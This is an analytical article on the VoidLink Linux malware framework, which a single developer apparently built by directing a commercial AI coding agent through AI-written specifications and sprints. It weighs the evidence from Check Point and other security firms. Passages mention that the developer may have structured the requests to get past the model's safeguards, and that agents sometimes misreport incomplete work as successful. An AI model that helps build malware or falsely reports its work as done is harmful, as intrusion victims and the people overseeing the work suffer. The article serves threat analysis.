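# How an AI coding agent was used to build the VoidLink malware

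## What is VoidLink, and how did its development files become public?

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux servers, particularly those that companies rent from cloud providers. A malware framework is a set of malicious programs and control tools that work together and that their owner can extend. Check Point Research, the research arm of the Israeli security software company Check Point, published the first public description of VoidLink on 13 January 2026 in *Unveiling VoidLink*. Its analysts thought at the time that several skilled developers had built the framework.

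A week later, Check Point Research changed its view in a second report, *VoidLink* (2026). It concluded that an AI system had written almost all of the code, probably under the direction of a single person. Check Point considers VoidLink the first documented case of truly advanced malware written mostly by AI. Most of the evidence came from working files that the developer had left exposed on a server.

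### What the framework does

After breaking into a Linux machine, an attacker installs VoidLink's implant, the part of the framework that runs on the compromised machine. The implant gathers information, keeps the attacker's access open, ideally for a long time, and carries out commands that an operator sends through a command-and-control server. The operator can use a Chinese-language web dashboard to see the infected machines, pick actions from menus and generate new versions of the implant with chosen features.

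Many of VoidLink's functions are in plugins, small programs that the operator loads into a running implant when needed. Check Point found 37 in the dashboard. Together they map the surrounding network, copy passwords and keys, spread to neighbouring machines and remove traces from logs. A few were unfinished, including a test that did nothing and another plugin that the analysts noted would not have worked. The framework also contains rootkits, software that hides malicious activity from a machine's administrators.

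The plugin system resembles that of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to imitate attackers. Check Point's *VoidLink*, a shorter post for general readers, notes that ransomware groups widely abused Cobalt Strike. The comparison matters for understanding VoidLink's purpose because a framework of this kind can be a legitimate product, a criminal one, or a legitimate product that later becomes a criminal one.

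VoidLink differs from most Linux malware in its focus on cloud servers. Once installed, the implant checks whether the machine belongs to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent, and the developer planned to add three more providers. It also checks whether it is running inside a container, a sealed package that cloud customers commonly use to run their software. It collects login details for cloud accounts and for Git, the system programmers use to store and share code. Check Point inferred from this that software engineers might be the intended targets, either for espionage or as a way into the software they release. Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, told Calcalist, in *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, that VoidLink was "almost a full operating system for attacks". The description is promotional, but VoidLink's components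 support much of it.

### Coding agents, specifications and sprints

A coding agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps by writing code, running it, reading the error messages and revising it. When a chatbot writes code, the user has to test it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) dates the shift towards agents in ordinary software development to 2025, when programmers began to give them written specifications instead of single requests.

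The agent was TRAE SOLO, the paid tier of TRAE. TRAE is a commercial programming environment, an application for writing, running and testing code, from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. TRAE advertised SOLO as an agent that operates the browser, the terminal and the editor while the user watches. freeCodeCamp, a teaching site for programmers, describes it similarly: the user states goals in plain English, delegates whole phases of the work and supervises the outcome. Neither TRAE nor SOLO was underground software or had any special connection with malware.

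In spec-driven development, the developer writes a specification, turns it into a plan, and breaks the plan into tasks before having an agent implement them one by one. The tasks are usually grouped into sprints, which are short, fixed blocks of development work that end in working code. Human teams used sprints long before coding agents existed. Check Point's analysts pointed out that sprints have an extra use with an agent, because each one leaves a working version that the developer can save and return to if the agent breaks something later.

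### The first report: several developers and a customer

In December 2025, Check Point found a small cluster of Linux malware samples that nobody had described before. Its research began with a copy submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The find looked unremarkable at first. *Check Point Research* (Underhill, 2026), an article on the trade site eSecurity Planet, quotes a remark that it "could be just any Linux rootkit".

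The samples were unfinished. Many still contained debug symbols, labels that help programmers trace faults and that malware authors normally remove before release. Differences between the samples suggested fast, continuing work. Over the following weeks, the analysts saw a working development build develop into a full modular framework, with new components and a command-and-control system. In the latest samples they examined for the January report, most components seemed close to completion.

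The 13 January report used the plural "developers" and, based on several features of the program, placed them in a Chinese-affiliated environment. It did not say which organisation, if any, they belonged to.

One reason VoidLink looked like the work of several people was the range of skills it required. The implant was written in Zig, a fairly uncommon programming language. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reported that the plugins were in C and the server software in Go, and Check Point's analysts also noted React, a toolkit for building web pages. People who write low-level Linux code well often don't build web dashboards. The rootkits added to this impression because they required detailed knowledge of the Linux kernel and had to work with several versions of it.

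VoidLink's other features showed polish more than technical skill. It had a server and a management console, which Check Point took as a sign of operational use rather than experimentation. It also had thorough documentation and an interface that let other programmers write plugins, an odd feature for a lone author to build. Check Point concluded that the framework was probably commercial, though it could not tell whether the buyers would be security testers, criminals or one particular customer. In its general post, Check Point described the level of "planning and investment" as typical of professionals.

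Calcalist quotes Check Point as later saying it had believed a well-resourced organisation was behind VoidLink, working either for commercial gain or on a targeted espionage operation. In March 2026 Check Point Research added that it had imagined a coordinated group and months of intensive development.

These inferences were reasonable, but the features only indicate how much work went into VoidLink. Estimating the number of developers from that requires an assumption about how much one person can do, and a coding agent that writes competent Zig, C, Go and React undermines that assumption. The conclusion about expertise holds up better, because somebody still had to know what a good Linux rootkit should do.

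On 13 January, Check Point had seen no evidence of real-world infections. It went further in its companion post to the second report, stating that VoidLink "was not deployed against victims". The lack of evidence did not justify that claim, and Cisco Talos later reported victims.

### The exposed files

While studying the samples, the analysts also monitored the servers the developer used and found several security lapses. One was an open directory, a folder on a web server whose contents anyone can list and download. Check Point links this directory to VoidLink's source code and to helper files that TRAE had generated automatically. These files preserve key portions of the user's original instructions to the agent. The developer had apparently copied them to the server along with the rest of the project folder.

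The lapses also exposed the planning documents, a large set of Chinese-language files with schedules, designs and coding rules for three teams. Check Point does not say whether these documents came from the same open directory.

It also gives no date for the find. Check Point may have had some of the developer's papers while it still believed a team was behind VoidLink, although the leak is usually described as coming after the first report. That report, published on 13 January, already mentioned "thorough documentation" as a reason to suspect a commercial purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Chinese-Made Malware Framework Targets Linux-Based Cloud Environments*, a summary of the report, attributed the plans for three more cloud providers to VoidLink's documentation. Check Point's interpretation certainly changed between the two reports.

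The planning documents at first made the team theory look stronger, because they named three teams and laid out more than 30 weeks of sprints, as a well-funded organisation would. But the earliest planning document is timestamped 27 November 2025, and a 30-week project starting then would have run until late June 2026. By mid-January, about seven weeks in, Check Point had samples in which most parts were nearly done. *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal*, in Infosecurity Magazine, gives the observed period as four weeks. That figure does not appear in Check Point's own report, but on either count the work was far ahead of the plan.

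A schedule that does not fit the facts is weak evidence of AI on its own, because managers pad schedules and a team might have started work long before anyone wrote the plan down. Check Point concluded that an AI wrote this timetable because the planning documents also had the even, exhaustive formatting that language models tend to produce, and the helper files showed that somebody had asked TRAE's agent for a plan of this general kind. The three teams then looked like headings in a generated document, since nothing in the files required three groups of people to exist.

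The 20 January report described a single individual who had probably taken VoidLink from concept to working software in less than a week. The analysts used the word "likely" both when attributing the work to one person and when describing how the agent had used the plan. By the end of March, Check Point Research had mostly dropped this caution. It wrote in its digest, without qualification, that a single developer had authored VoidLink with TRAE SOLO, and it cited no new evidence for the firmer wording.

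The digest also advises analysts to assume from the start that AI may have helped to write any malware they examine, because AI's part in VoidLink was "invisible" until the developer's mistake exposed it. The claim that it was invisible is overstated. On 16 January, four days before Check Point's second report, the cloud security company Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80% after examining the program files (*VoidLink threat analysis*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) credited Sysdig with being first to raise the possibility. The leak was still indispensable for learning how the developer had organised the work, which analysts could not have determined from the malware.

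### What Check Point holds, and who is investigating

Check Point has unusually good material for a malware investigation. It includes samples from different stages of development, substantial portions of the source code, the planning documents, test results and the TRAE helper files, many of them with timestamps. Check Point can therefore compare what the developer asked for with the resulting plan, and the plan with the finished code.

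It does not have the full conversation between the developer and the agent. The helper files preserve a condensed version of the opening instructions, but after that the record mostly shows results. Analysts cannot tell from these files how often the developer rejected the agent's code, how much of it the developer rewrote by hand, or what help came from other tools and other people. These gaps matter because the claim that AI wrote nearly everything under one person's direction is about that missing exchange. The developer's identity and intentions are also unknown.

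Other investigators can check part of Check Point's account against a second set of the developer's working files. *Illuminating VoidLink*, by Elastic Security Labs, describes this separate cache, which contains source code, compiled programs and deployment scripts for VoidLink's rootkits but does not cover the rest of the framework. Elastic attributed the cache to the same Chinese-speaking actor because of matching comments in the code and the use of the same cloud provider.

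Nearly everyone who has examined VoidLink closely works for a company that sells protection against it. Check Point's first report ends by recommending two Check Point products. Sysdig's analysis explains which of its own detection rules catch the malware, and Cisco Talos ends with a list of Cisco's. This is normal in the field, where companies pay for research partly to advertise themselves. It is a reason to read phrases like "a new era" with some reserve, though not to suspect that anyone invented a timestamp. The companies also compete with each other, so they gain from finding what a rival missed. For example, Cisco Talos reported VoidLink victims going back to September 2025, two months before Check Point thinks the project probably began.

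## How was the work divided between the developer and the AI agent?

According to Check Point Research, the developer first gave TRAE SOLO a design file, a small existing codebase and general guidelines. The agent turned these into an architecture, a development plan and coding rules. It then wrote the framework sprint by sprint, while the developer checked the results and adjusted the specifications.

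Programmers had only recently begun to work in this order. *Spec-driven development* (2025), a short note from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, described the approach on 5 November as emerging, with a definition that was still changing. Thoughtworks had already seen many developers adopt it. VoidLink's earliest planning document dates from about three weeks later, so its developer was following a current trend in ordinary programming.

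Check Point has documents from the planning stage and the resulting code, but much less from the time in between, so parts of its account are inference.

Two of the company's researchers, Pedro Drimel and Sven Rath, later gave more details in an interview on the podcast Cybersecurity Today. While Rath, who found the malware, was on a two-week Christmas holiday, colleagues watching the developer's server downloaded the source code, the plugins and the framework's documentation from the open directory. The January report is less specific. It attributes the exposure of the planning documents to the developer's security lapses in general and mentions the open directory only for the TRAE helper files. The interview also suggests that the analysts had read about the three teams before they published their first report on 13 January. Rath said that they "fell into the trap" of believing the teams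 were real.

### The starting materials

Check Point recovered a Chinese-language document that TRAE generated from the developer's opening instructions, but not the full conversation behind it. This document is the best evidence for how the project began, and it shows that the developer asked for a design and a development plan before asking for any malware. Check Point could not tell whether the developer planned first for efficiency or to get past the model's safeguards.

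The instructions refer to a text file whose name means "C2 architecture" (C2 is short for command and control). Check Point thinks the file probably contained the platform's basic design, but its report does not describe the contents. The TRAE document ends with the agent waiting for the developer to provide the file. So there is good evidence that the developer had a design to hand over, but none about how detailed it was or who wrote it. The developer could have written it from experience, adapted somebody else's design or drafted it with a different AI system.

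The evidence for the existing codebase is weaker. Check Point inferred that the developer had given the agent a minimal codebase to start from because one item in the instructions concerned a code repository, a store of project files. It also thinks the agent later rewrote that code completely. TechRadar's *Hackers have finally made sophisticated AI generated malware* calls the starting material "skeleton code", which could mean anything from a set of mostly empty folders to a simple program that already communicated with a server. Check Point's report includes none of the original code, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of VoidLink the developer had before the agent started.

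There is even less information about the guidelines. In its March digest, Check Point Research says only that the developer defined the project's goals and constraints.

### The planning documents

Far more material survives from the agent's plan. The planning documents are Markdown files, which are plain text with simple symbols for headings and lists. Both people and language models can read Markdown easily, so programmers often use it to instruct coding agents.

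Check Point lists eleven folders of these documents. Several held the kind of material a team writes before coding, such as sprint schedules, task lists, architecture and module designs, coding standards and definitions of the messages that parts of the framework exchange. Others held technical research, assessments of the architecture and proposals for implementing particular features. The rest contained progress reports, bug reports, test reports and deployment guides. Teams normally write these once some code exists, so documentation probably continued throughout the work.

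The earliest document sets out a 20-week schedule for the three teams and refers to companion files that would cover each sprint in depth. The initial plan also came with separate files on how to write and maintain the code. Check Point mentions more than 30 weeks of planned work in total, so later documents presumably extended the schedule.

Check Point concluded that a language model had written the planning documents and that some of them were direct answers to the opening request. But on Cybersecurity Today, one of its researchers first said that developers no longer have to code by hand but still have to design the system and write the specifications. The host, Jim Love, objected that a friend had used ChatGPT to write all the specifications for a sophisticated Linux program. The researcher then agreed that a language model had helped to write VoidLink's specifications too, and mentioned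 their "grandiose statements" as a sign of it. That left a narrower claim, that the developer still had to know which features to ask for.

Other companies describe the division differently. In February 2026, the threat intelligence company S2W wrote that the developer had led planning and specifications while AI wrote most of the code. Sysdig, whose assessment The Hacker News quotes, thought that a skilled developer had supplied the architecture and security expertise, and that AI had sped up the more repetitive work, such as debug messages, templates and boilerplate (standard code that changes little from one program to the next).

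The Hacker News presented Check Point's report as support for Sysdig's hypothesis. The report does support the idea that AI helped a single developer, but the two companies disagree about who produced the architecture. Check Point has the better evidence, because Sysdig had only the program files. Sysdig could still be partly right, because the agent may have expanded an architecture that a person had already worked out in the design file.

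### The three virtual teams

The plan divided the work among a Core team writing in Zig, an Arsenal team writing in C and a Backend team writing in Go. Check Point Research later called them "virtual teams". S2W found that the malware had a core, a set of plugins and a command-and-control server, and Cisco Talos had reported that the plugins were written in C and the server in Go. The Core team therefore seems to have covered the implant, the Arsenal team the plugins and the Backend team the server.

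Dividing the work this way can be useful even if the teams have no members, because each language has its own tools and conventions. An agent is also more likely to complete a small, separate task than a large one that involves the whole project.

Rath said on Cybersecurity Today that the developer gave the documentation to one agent, which was "simulating these teams" as it worked through the specifications. Check Point's written reports also refer to one agent. Press accounts sometimes make the teams sound like separate AI systems. TechRadar wrote of three AI "teams" sharing the development, although the same article describes a single agent.

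Public information does not establish that three separate agents ran, either simultaneously or in turn. "Simulating" might mean that the agent took on a different role for each team, or only that it completed tasks from three lists. Rath did not say which.

### Implementation, sprint by sprint

Check Point inferred from the plan, the source code and the close match between them that the agent wrote VoidLink. It has not described any log of the agent doing so. In its March digest, Check Point Research nevertheless stated as fact that the agent had built the framework sprint by sprint, with working, testable code at the end of each one.

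In a workflow of this kind, the developer gives the agent the documents for one sprint, which list the features to build, the coding rules and the acceptance criteria that a feature must meet to count as finished. The agent writes the code and its tests, then corrects what fails. At the end of the sprint, the developer can try the result by hand, change the specifications and plan the next sprint. Check Point's analysts reproduced the process in much the same way and found that precise documents left the model less room for interpretation.

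The rootkit files Elastic Security Labs obtained look less orderly. One folder contained ten successive versions of the same small program and six of another. Comments in another file sorted fixes into five numbered phases, which ran from security flaws to compatibility, stability and defences. According to a comment elsewhere, the developer had replaced one method with another because it was "more stable". Elastic concluded that somebody had repeatedly prompted, tested and refined individual components, and saw this as the small-scale counterpart of the planning Check Point had described.

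If every sprint had gone smoothly, the developer could have handed over the documents, waited, and then checked the result. Ten attempts at one program suggest closer involvement, unless the agent made them on its own. Elastic's word "prompted" implies that a person requested them, but file names and comments are weak evidence of that. The rootkits may also not be typical of the project. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so they probably needed more attention than parts such as the dashboard.

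Other signs suggest that the developer did not look very closely at the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* summarises an analysis of the implant that the security company Ontinue published on 9 February. Ontinue found numbered phase labels, wordy debug logs and documentation inside the finished program, and inferred that a coding agent had produced the implant with limited human review.

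Security Buzz (2026) notes that Ontinue worked from the compiled program, whereas Check Point had the development files. Leftovers such as debug messages show that nobody had cleaned up the code, but not that nobody had read it. VoidLink was also unfinished, and programmers often leave debug messages in place until a product is ready. S2W expected the developer to remove or disguise them later.

### Who tested it?

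Check Point's statements about who tested the malware seem to conflict. In the summary of its January report, Check Point wrote that the model had probably tested the malware from end to end, but later in the report it wrote that the workflow leaves testing, integration and specification changes to the developer. Both can be true if the agent ran automated tests on each feature and the developer then tried out the whole product.

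The surviving documents mostly cover planned checks and their results. The plan included acceptance criteria, and on Cybersecurity Today the researchers mentioned specific requirements for checking that every stage worked. There was also a folder of test reports. Check Point used one test document, from about a week into the project, to show that VoidLink was functional by then.

Check Point does not say who wrote the test reports. If the agent wrote them, as it probably wrote the plan, it was assessing its own code, and coding agents sometimes report success when part of the work is missing. The samples are better evidence. Most components in the latest ones were close to completion, but the checks evidently missed some problems, since the dashboard offered a plugin that the analysts thought would not have worked.

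There is no public record of the developer's own testing, but the copy on VirusTotal that started the investigation may be a trace of it. The researchers said on the podcast that malware authors often upload their programs to see how many antivirus products detect them, so the developer may have submitted this copy. They added that it could equally have come from a victim or somebody who found it online.

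### Preparing VoidLink for use

The published evidence that the developer prepared VoidLink for distribution is a folder of deployment guides, which Check Point describes as quick-start and production instructions. Deployment means installing a program where people will use it. The guides could have been for customers, partners or the developer alone, and the agent may have added them because software projects usually have such a folder. They are not evidence that the developer sold VoidLink or gave it to anyone.

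Besides documents, Elastic's cache contained working scripts for installing the rootkits. Elastic took details in these scripts as a sign that somebody was already using VoidLink in operations.

The developer seems to have run the server without the AI. On Cybersecurity Today, one of the researchers blamed the AI for some of VoidLink's lapses in secrecy, such as debug symbols in every build and a command-and-control server that identified itself by name to anyone who contacted it. But the researcher attributed the open directory that exposed the AI's role to the developer, who had started a web server and left it open. The dashboard was also accessible without a login for a short time.

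### The developer as product owner

Check Point compares the developer to a product owner, a role in Scrum, which is a common way of running software teams in sprints. A product owner decides what the team builds and in what order, then judges the result, but leaves the coding to others.

In March, Check Point Research wrote that VoidLink's author had acted as product owner by "directing, reviewing, and refining" while the agent "did the actual work". Its analysts had first made the comparison in January, after trying the workflow themselves, to describe the role of anyone who works with a coding agent. It may well fit VoidLink's author too, but the published files don't show how much reviewing took place, and Ontinue's findings suggest there wasn't much.

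Comparing the developer to a product owner may also understate the developer's technical contribution. Product owners usually say what they want and let engineers work out how to build it. This developer apparently started with a technical design and some code, and had no engineers to point out bad ideas.

How much of VoidLink was AI's work depends partly on whether we count only the code or the whole project. In January, Check Point attributed VoidLink "almost entirely" to AI, while TechRadar wrote that it "isn't a fully AI generated malware". Rath (2026) went furthest, calling it "fully end-to-end AI-generated" in *Spec-driven malware*, the abstract of an October conference talk. That could be close to the truth for the code, but it is too strong for the whole project, since even on Check Point's account the developer set the goals and probably supplied the first design.

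In the abstract, Rath also announces a successor to VoidLink in a different programming language, Rust. Rath argues that programming languages and frameworks become interchangeable when a specification describes the idea and an AI system turns it into code. Rath does not say in the abstract who or what rewrote VoidLink. If the argument is right, the specification is the most durable part of such a project. In VoidLink's case, it is also the part where the human contribution is hardest to measure.

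### TRAE and the unknown model

The helper files are strong evidence that the developer used TRAE for the opening instructions, but weaker evidence that the developer used it for everything that followed. The developer kept the helper files alongside the source code, so the work likely continued in TRAE, but the same planning documents would have worked with another coding agent. Check Point used the ordinary version of TRAE for its own trial and said that "any frontend for agentic models would work". Check Point Research's digest groups TRAE with Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, which all let a developer direct an agent through written specifications.

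The developer's use of TRAE doesn't establish which language model wrote the code, because TRAE is an application that has offered several models. TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025) reports that in May 2025 TRAE ran on ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro and could also use two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Unveiling Trae*, an analysis by the security company Unit 221B, mentions free access to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The selection may have changed by the time the developer started work on VoidLink.

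No published account names the model, and Check Point's researchers said on Cybersecurity Today that they did not know which one it was. One of them believed the developer had used a MacBook. The strongest coding models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so the researcher thought the model more likely ran on an outside company's servers. Not knowing the model limits what anyone can learn from the case about particular models. Check Point notes that the choice of model affects the code's quality and style, even if detailed specifications reduce the differences.

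ByteDance does not appear to have commented on VoidLink, and the reports in The Hacker News and TechRadar include no statement from it. The company might be able to fill some of the gaps, because Unit 221B found that TRAE collected extensive data about its use and could track users persistently. It is not publicly known whether ByteDance still has any data from this developer's sessions or whether any investigator has asked for it.

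## How fast was it built, and what does the comparison with three human teams mean?

VoidLink was working by 4 December 2025, a week after the date on its earliest planning document. The evidence for that is fairly good. The claim that one developer and an AI agent did in that week what would have taken three teams 30 weeks is much weaker, because the 30-week figure comes from a schedule that a language model wrote.

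### The dates

Check Point Research dates the start of the project to 27 November, the timestamp on the earliest planning document. According to a test document from 4 December, VoidLink was functional and had grown to more than 88,000 lines of code. By then, somebody had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, which led to the investigation.

File timestamps depend on the clock of the computer that made them, and copying or editing a file can change them. The upload date is harder to dispute because VirusTotal records it independently. Check Point's report doesn't give the exact day, but the upload is evidence that a compiled VoidLink existed by early December. It doesn't show how much source code there was or how many of the functions worked.

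The start date is less certain than the end date. The earliest plan mentioned here is from 27 November, but the developer apparently had some code by then. Cisco Talos also believes that the victims it traced back to September had version 1.0 of VoidLink, while the leaked documents cover work from version 2.0 onwards. If version 1.0 was substantial, the developer spent the week in question on a rewrite.

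Check Point's accounts of the duration vary slightly. The January report's summary says the first functional implant took "under a week", and the report dates the test document to "a mere week" after the start. On Cybersecurity Today, Rath said the timestamps showed that "this whole thing has been written in six days". The difference of a day matters much less than whether the developer had the whole framework by then or only a first working implant.

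### What was finished after a week?

The samples that Check Point Research found in December were unfinished. Rath could download new versions of the malware from the developer's server, and each had more features than the previous day's. Rath said it was hard to keep up.

So "this whole thing" probably means the 88,000 lines that existed on 4 December, since it can't mean VoidLink as Check Point described it in January. Some press reports went further. Paganini (2026), in *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI*, wrote that the malware was "fully functional in under a week". Calcalist wrote that the model had completed the 88,000 lines "required" in about a week, which implies that the plan had called for that number. Check Point's report gives the figure only as the size VoidLink had reached on the day of the test.

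Check Point's own March digest doesn't clearly distinguish finishing the plan from producing a first working implant. It says that a 30-week effort "was executed in under a week", which would mean that the agent had finished the plan, but the same paragraph says that VoidLink reached its first functional implant around 4 December. A first working implant could come early in a long plan, particularly when every sprint is supposed to end in working code.

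To compare the plan with the work actually done, we would need to know which sprints were complete on 4 December. Check Point has not published this, although it holds the schedules, progress reports and much of the source code. If the developer had finished a quarter of a 30-week plan, for instance, they would have done seven and a half weeks of scheduled work in one week.

The January samples allow a more cautious estimate because most of their components were nearly complete, about seven weeks after the earliest planning document. If the plan was nearly complete too, the developer worked about three times as fast as a 20-week schedule, or four times as fast as a 30-week one. This is rough, because the plan may have included work that doesn't appear in the samples.

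### Was the plan 16, 20 or 30 weeks long?

Check Point's technical report gives a figure of 20 weeks, from the earliest planning document, and one of 30 weeks, from the leaked material as a whole. Paganini combined them into a range of 20–30 weeks.

Techzine's *As VoidLink proves, malware is becoming AI-driven* gives sixteen to thirty weeks instead. The lower figure doesn't appear in the text of Check Point's technical report, its blog post or its March digest. It may refer to a single team's part of the schedule, but Techzine doesn't say where it came from.

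Measured against one week, a 20-week plan implies a twentyfold speed-up and a 30-week plan a thirtyfold one. Most coverage used the 30-week figure, but the 20-week figure has the clearer source because Check Point ties it to a particular dated document.

### The 50-hour weeks

TechRadar's headline says that VoidLink mimicked the work of three development teams "working 50 hours a week". The article mentions the 30 weeks and the 88,000 lines, but not the hours.

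The text of Check Point's technical report doesn't give weekly hours, nor do the company's blog post, the March digest or the two researchers on the podcast. The blog post says only that AI compressed the work of "multiple teams working over months" into days. In a statement to The Hacker News, Smadja said that such a project had "previously required coordinated teams and significant resources", but he gave no hours.

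TechRadar doesn't name a source for the figure, so there is no good reason to attribute it to Check Point. It may still have come from an image in Check Point's report that shows a translated development plan for the three teams, since such a plan might include working hours.

The headline is also unclear. It could mean that every member of each team worked 50 hours a week, or that each team worked 50 hours a week in total, which is little more than one full-time job. The table below assumes that each team worked for 50 hours a week and counts team-hours, where a team-hour is one hour of work by one team of any size.

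| Length of plan | Team-hours for three teams | Length compared with one week |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 weeks | 2,400 | 16 times |
| 20 weeks | 3,000 | 20 times |
| 30 weeks | 4,500 | 30 times |

The amount of work in 4,500 team-hours depends on the size of the teams. With one person in each team, it would be 4,500 person-hours, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person. With five people in each, it would be 22,500 person-hours, or about eleven years. No published source gives the size of the teams, and they may never have had one, since they seem to have existed only in the plan.

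The 50-hour week also doesn't affect the comparison if the developer and the imaginary teams worked the same hours. Three teams working for 30 weeks put in 90 team-weeks, against the developer's one week, so the ratio is 90 to 1 whether everyone works 50 hours a week or 35.

We don't know how many hours the developer worked. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps, so the developer might have spent 20 hours on VoidLink that week or 100. Without a record of the sessions, nobody can calculate how much human labour the first build took or how much the agent saved.

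### What 88,000 lines can tell us

Producing 88,000 lines in seven days means averaging about 12,600 lines a day, or more than 500 an hour around the clock. Nobody types working code that fast. If the developer really started with very little, the line count is good evidence that a machine wrote most of the code.

The short build time also limits how closely the developer could have checked the code. Reading 88,000 lines at 500 an hour would take 176 hours, and a week has only 168. The developer may have read the important parts carefully or relied on tests, but couldn't have reviewed every line in a week at that rate.

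The line count is much less helpful as a measure of how much useful work the agent did. It comes from one of the project's own reports, and Check Point doesn't say whether its analysts counted the lines themselves or whether the total includes comments, blank lines, tests or libraries that other people wrote. The March digest describes the total as "88,000 lines of functional code", but the January report says only that the program was functional and had that many lines, and a working program can contain a lot of code that does nothing useful.

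Language models also tend to write more code than a task needs. According to The Hacker News, the signs of AI that Sysdig found in VoidLink included uniform debug messages across all modules and response templates that covered every possible field. A human team might have left much of this out and written a shorter program that did the same things. That team would look less productive if measured by lines of code, although its code could well be easier to maintain.

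### Is 30 weeks a fair estimate for human teams?

In January, Check Point Research wrote that VoidLink "was presented as a 30-week engineering effort". By March, it was describing this schedule as what the work "normally would have been". That makes the schedule an estimate of how long people would need, but Check Point reported no new evidence for the estimate, such as a comparison with a similar framework that people had built.

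Calcalist attributes the gap to the model having planned for a human team and then done the work itself. That is plausible, since language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including project plans, and may well produce a schedule like one a manager would write. The schedule could still be a poor estimate. It was not based on any particular team, as far as anyone knows, and nobody tested it by giving the specifications to human programmers.

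Such a plan includes time for coordination as well as writing code. Three teams have to agree on how their components will communicate, wait for each other and report on progress. A single developer avoids much of this with or without AI, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from not having teams.

On the other hand, one person would have to do the work of all three teams. Without AI, this developer might have needed far more than 30 weeks, or might never have finished the dashboard or the rootkits. The schedule could be too long or too short, and it doesn't show how long the same person would have taken without an agent, which would be more useful to know.

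Check Point's analysts repeated the workflow with the leaked specifications but didn't report how long it took. They wrote that the model "slowly began" to produce similar code and, a paragraph later, that it "quickly implemented" what they asked for. A record of the hours per sprint would have shown how much of the developer's week the agent needed for coding once the plan existed.

### How much do coding agents speed up ordinary work?

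Controlled trials of ordinary programming have found much smaller effects. The best known is by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

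The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. If experienced programmers can misjudge their own work this badly, any unmeasured figure for time saved deserves little confidence, including the one for VoidLink, which is a model's guess about three imaginary teams.

METR began a second trial, closer in time to VoidLink, in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because some programmers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

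An 18% saving means working about 1.2 times as fast, far less than 20 or 30 times. But the trials don't show that the VoidLink timeline is false. METR's participants were changing large, established projects they already knew well, and their code had to meet those projects' standards. VoidLink's developer was working on a mostly new program with no colleagues to satisfy. Agents are well suited to producing a lot of new code from detailed instructions, and the developer could accept rough results.

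The trials also included similar work by the same people without AI, which the VoidLink comparison lacks. Their numbers are therefore more reliable as measurements, even though the work was less like building malware. Coding agents have improved considerably since both trials, so the results are a better guide to the period when VoidLink was built than to what a developer could do now.

Faster development doesn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use.

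## What shows that AI wrote most of the code?

An AI system almost certainly wrote some of VoidLink's code, and probably most of it. Nobody has published a record of the agent writing the malware, so investigators have inferred this from other evidence, the best of which comes from the leaked files. Comments, log messages and other details of the malware fit the same conclusion but could not have settled it alone.

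Sysdig described VoidLink as AI-assisted, which would be true even if a model had written only the repetitive parts. Check Point Research made a stronger claim, attributing it "almost entirely" to AI. Most of the evidence supports Sysdig's claim much better than Check Point's.

### The helper files and the planning documents

TRAE's helper files are the most direct evidence that the developer used AI at all. They are hard to explain unless somebody asked TRAE's agent for help with a command-and-control platform.

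But the instructions preserved in the helper files ask for documents, including an architecture summary and a technical roadmap, not for code. Somebody could have written the program by hand from the roadmap. That would be a strange choice for someone already using a coding agent, but these files alone don't rule it out.

The style of the planning documents is also weak evidence on its own, because people write long, evenly formatted documents too, particularly in companies that use templates. Combined with the developer's request for a plan, though, the style makes it very probable that AI wrote the plan. Check Point connected the plan with the code mainly by comparing the two.

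### The match between the coding rules and the code

Check Point's analysts compared the plan's coding rules with the source code they had recovered. The code's conventions, structure and implementation patterns matched the rules so closely that the analysts saw "little room for doubt" that whoever wrote the code had followed those exact instructions.

This conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because programmers in a disciplined team are also supposed to follow a rulebook, and software can enforce much of it. Go and Zig, for example, both come with tools that format code automatically. But people in a hurry take shortcuts and forget rules, so close compliance throughout a large program would be unusual. Automatic formatting also wouldn't explain a match in structure.

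The rules could also have come from the code. A coding agent can read an existing program and write down its conventions, and the developer's opening instructions mentioned a code repository. If the developer already had a substantial program, the rules might partly describe that older work. Check Point thinks the starting code was minimal and that the agent later rewrote all of it, so any such effect would be small. Check Point describes the rules as part of the initial plan but doesn't date the source files that match them.

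Readers largely have to trust Check Point on how close the match is. The side-by-side comparison in its report shows code headers, which are among the easiest things to copy from a template. The report doesn't state how many files the analysts compared or how many departures from the rules they found. Check Point Research repeated the finding in its March digest but added no measurements.

The match therefore ties the code to the plan but doesn't identify the programmer. For that, the speed of the work is better evidence.

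### Check Point's reproduction

Check Point also tested whether an agent could have done the work. Its analysts gave the leaked specifications to an agent, which produced code that "resembled the actual source code of VoidLink in structure and content".

If the agent in this test had written a program that didn't work or looked nothing like VoidLink, it would have been much harder to argue that an agent had built the original. The result suggests that the specifications were enough for an agent to build similar code, at least for the parts the analysts tried, but it doesn't show that the developer made the original that way.

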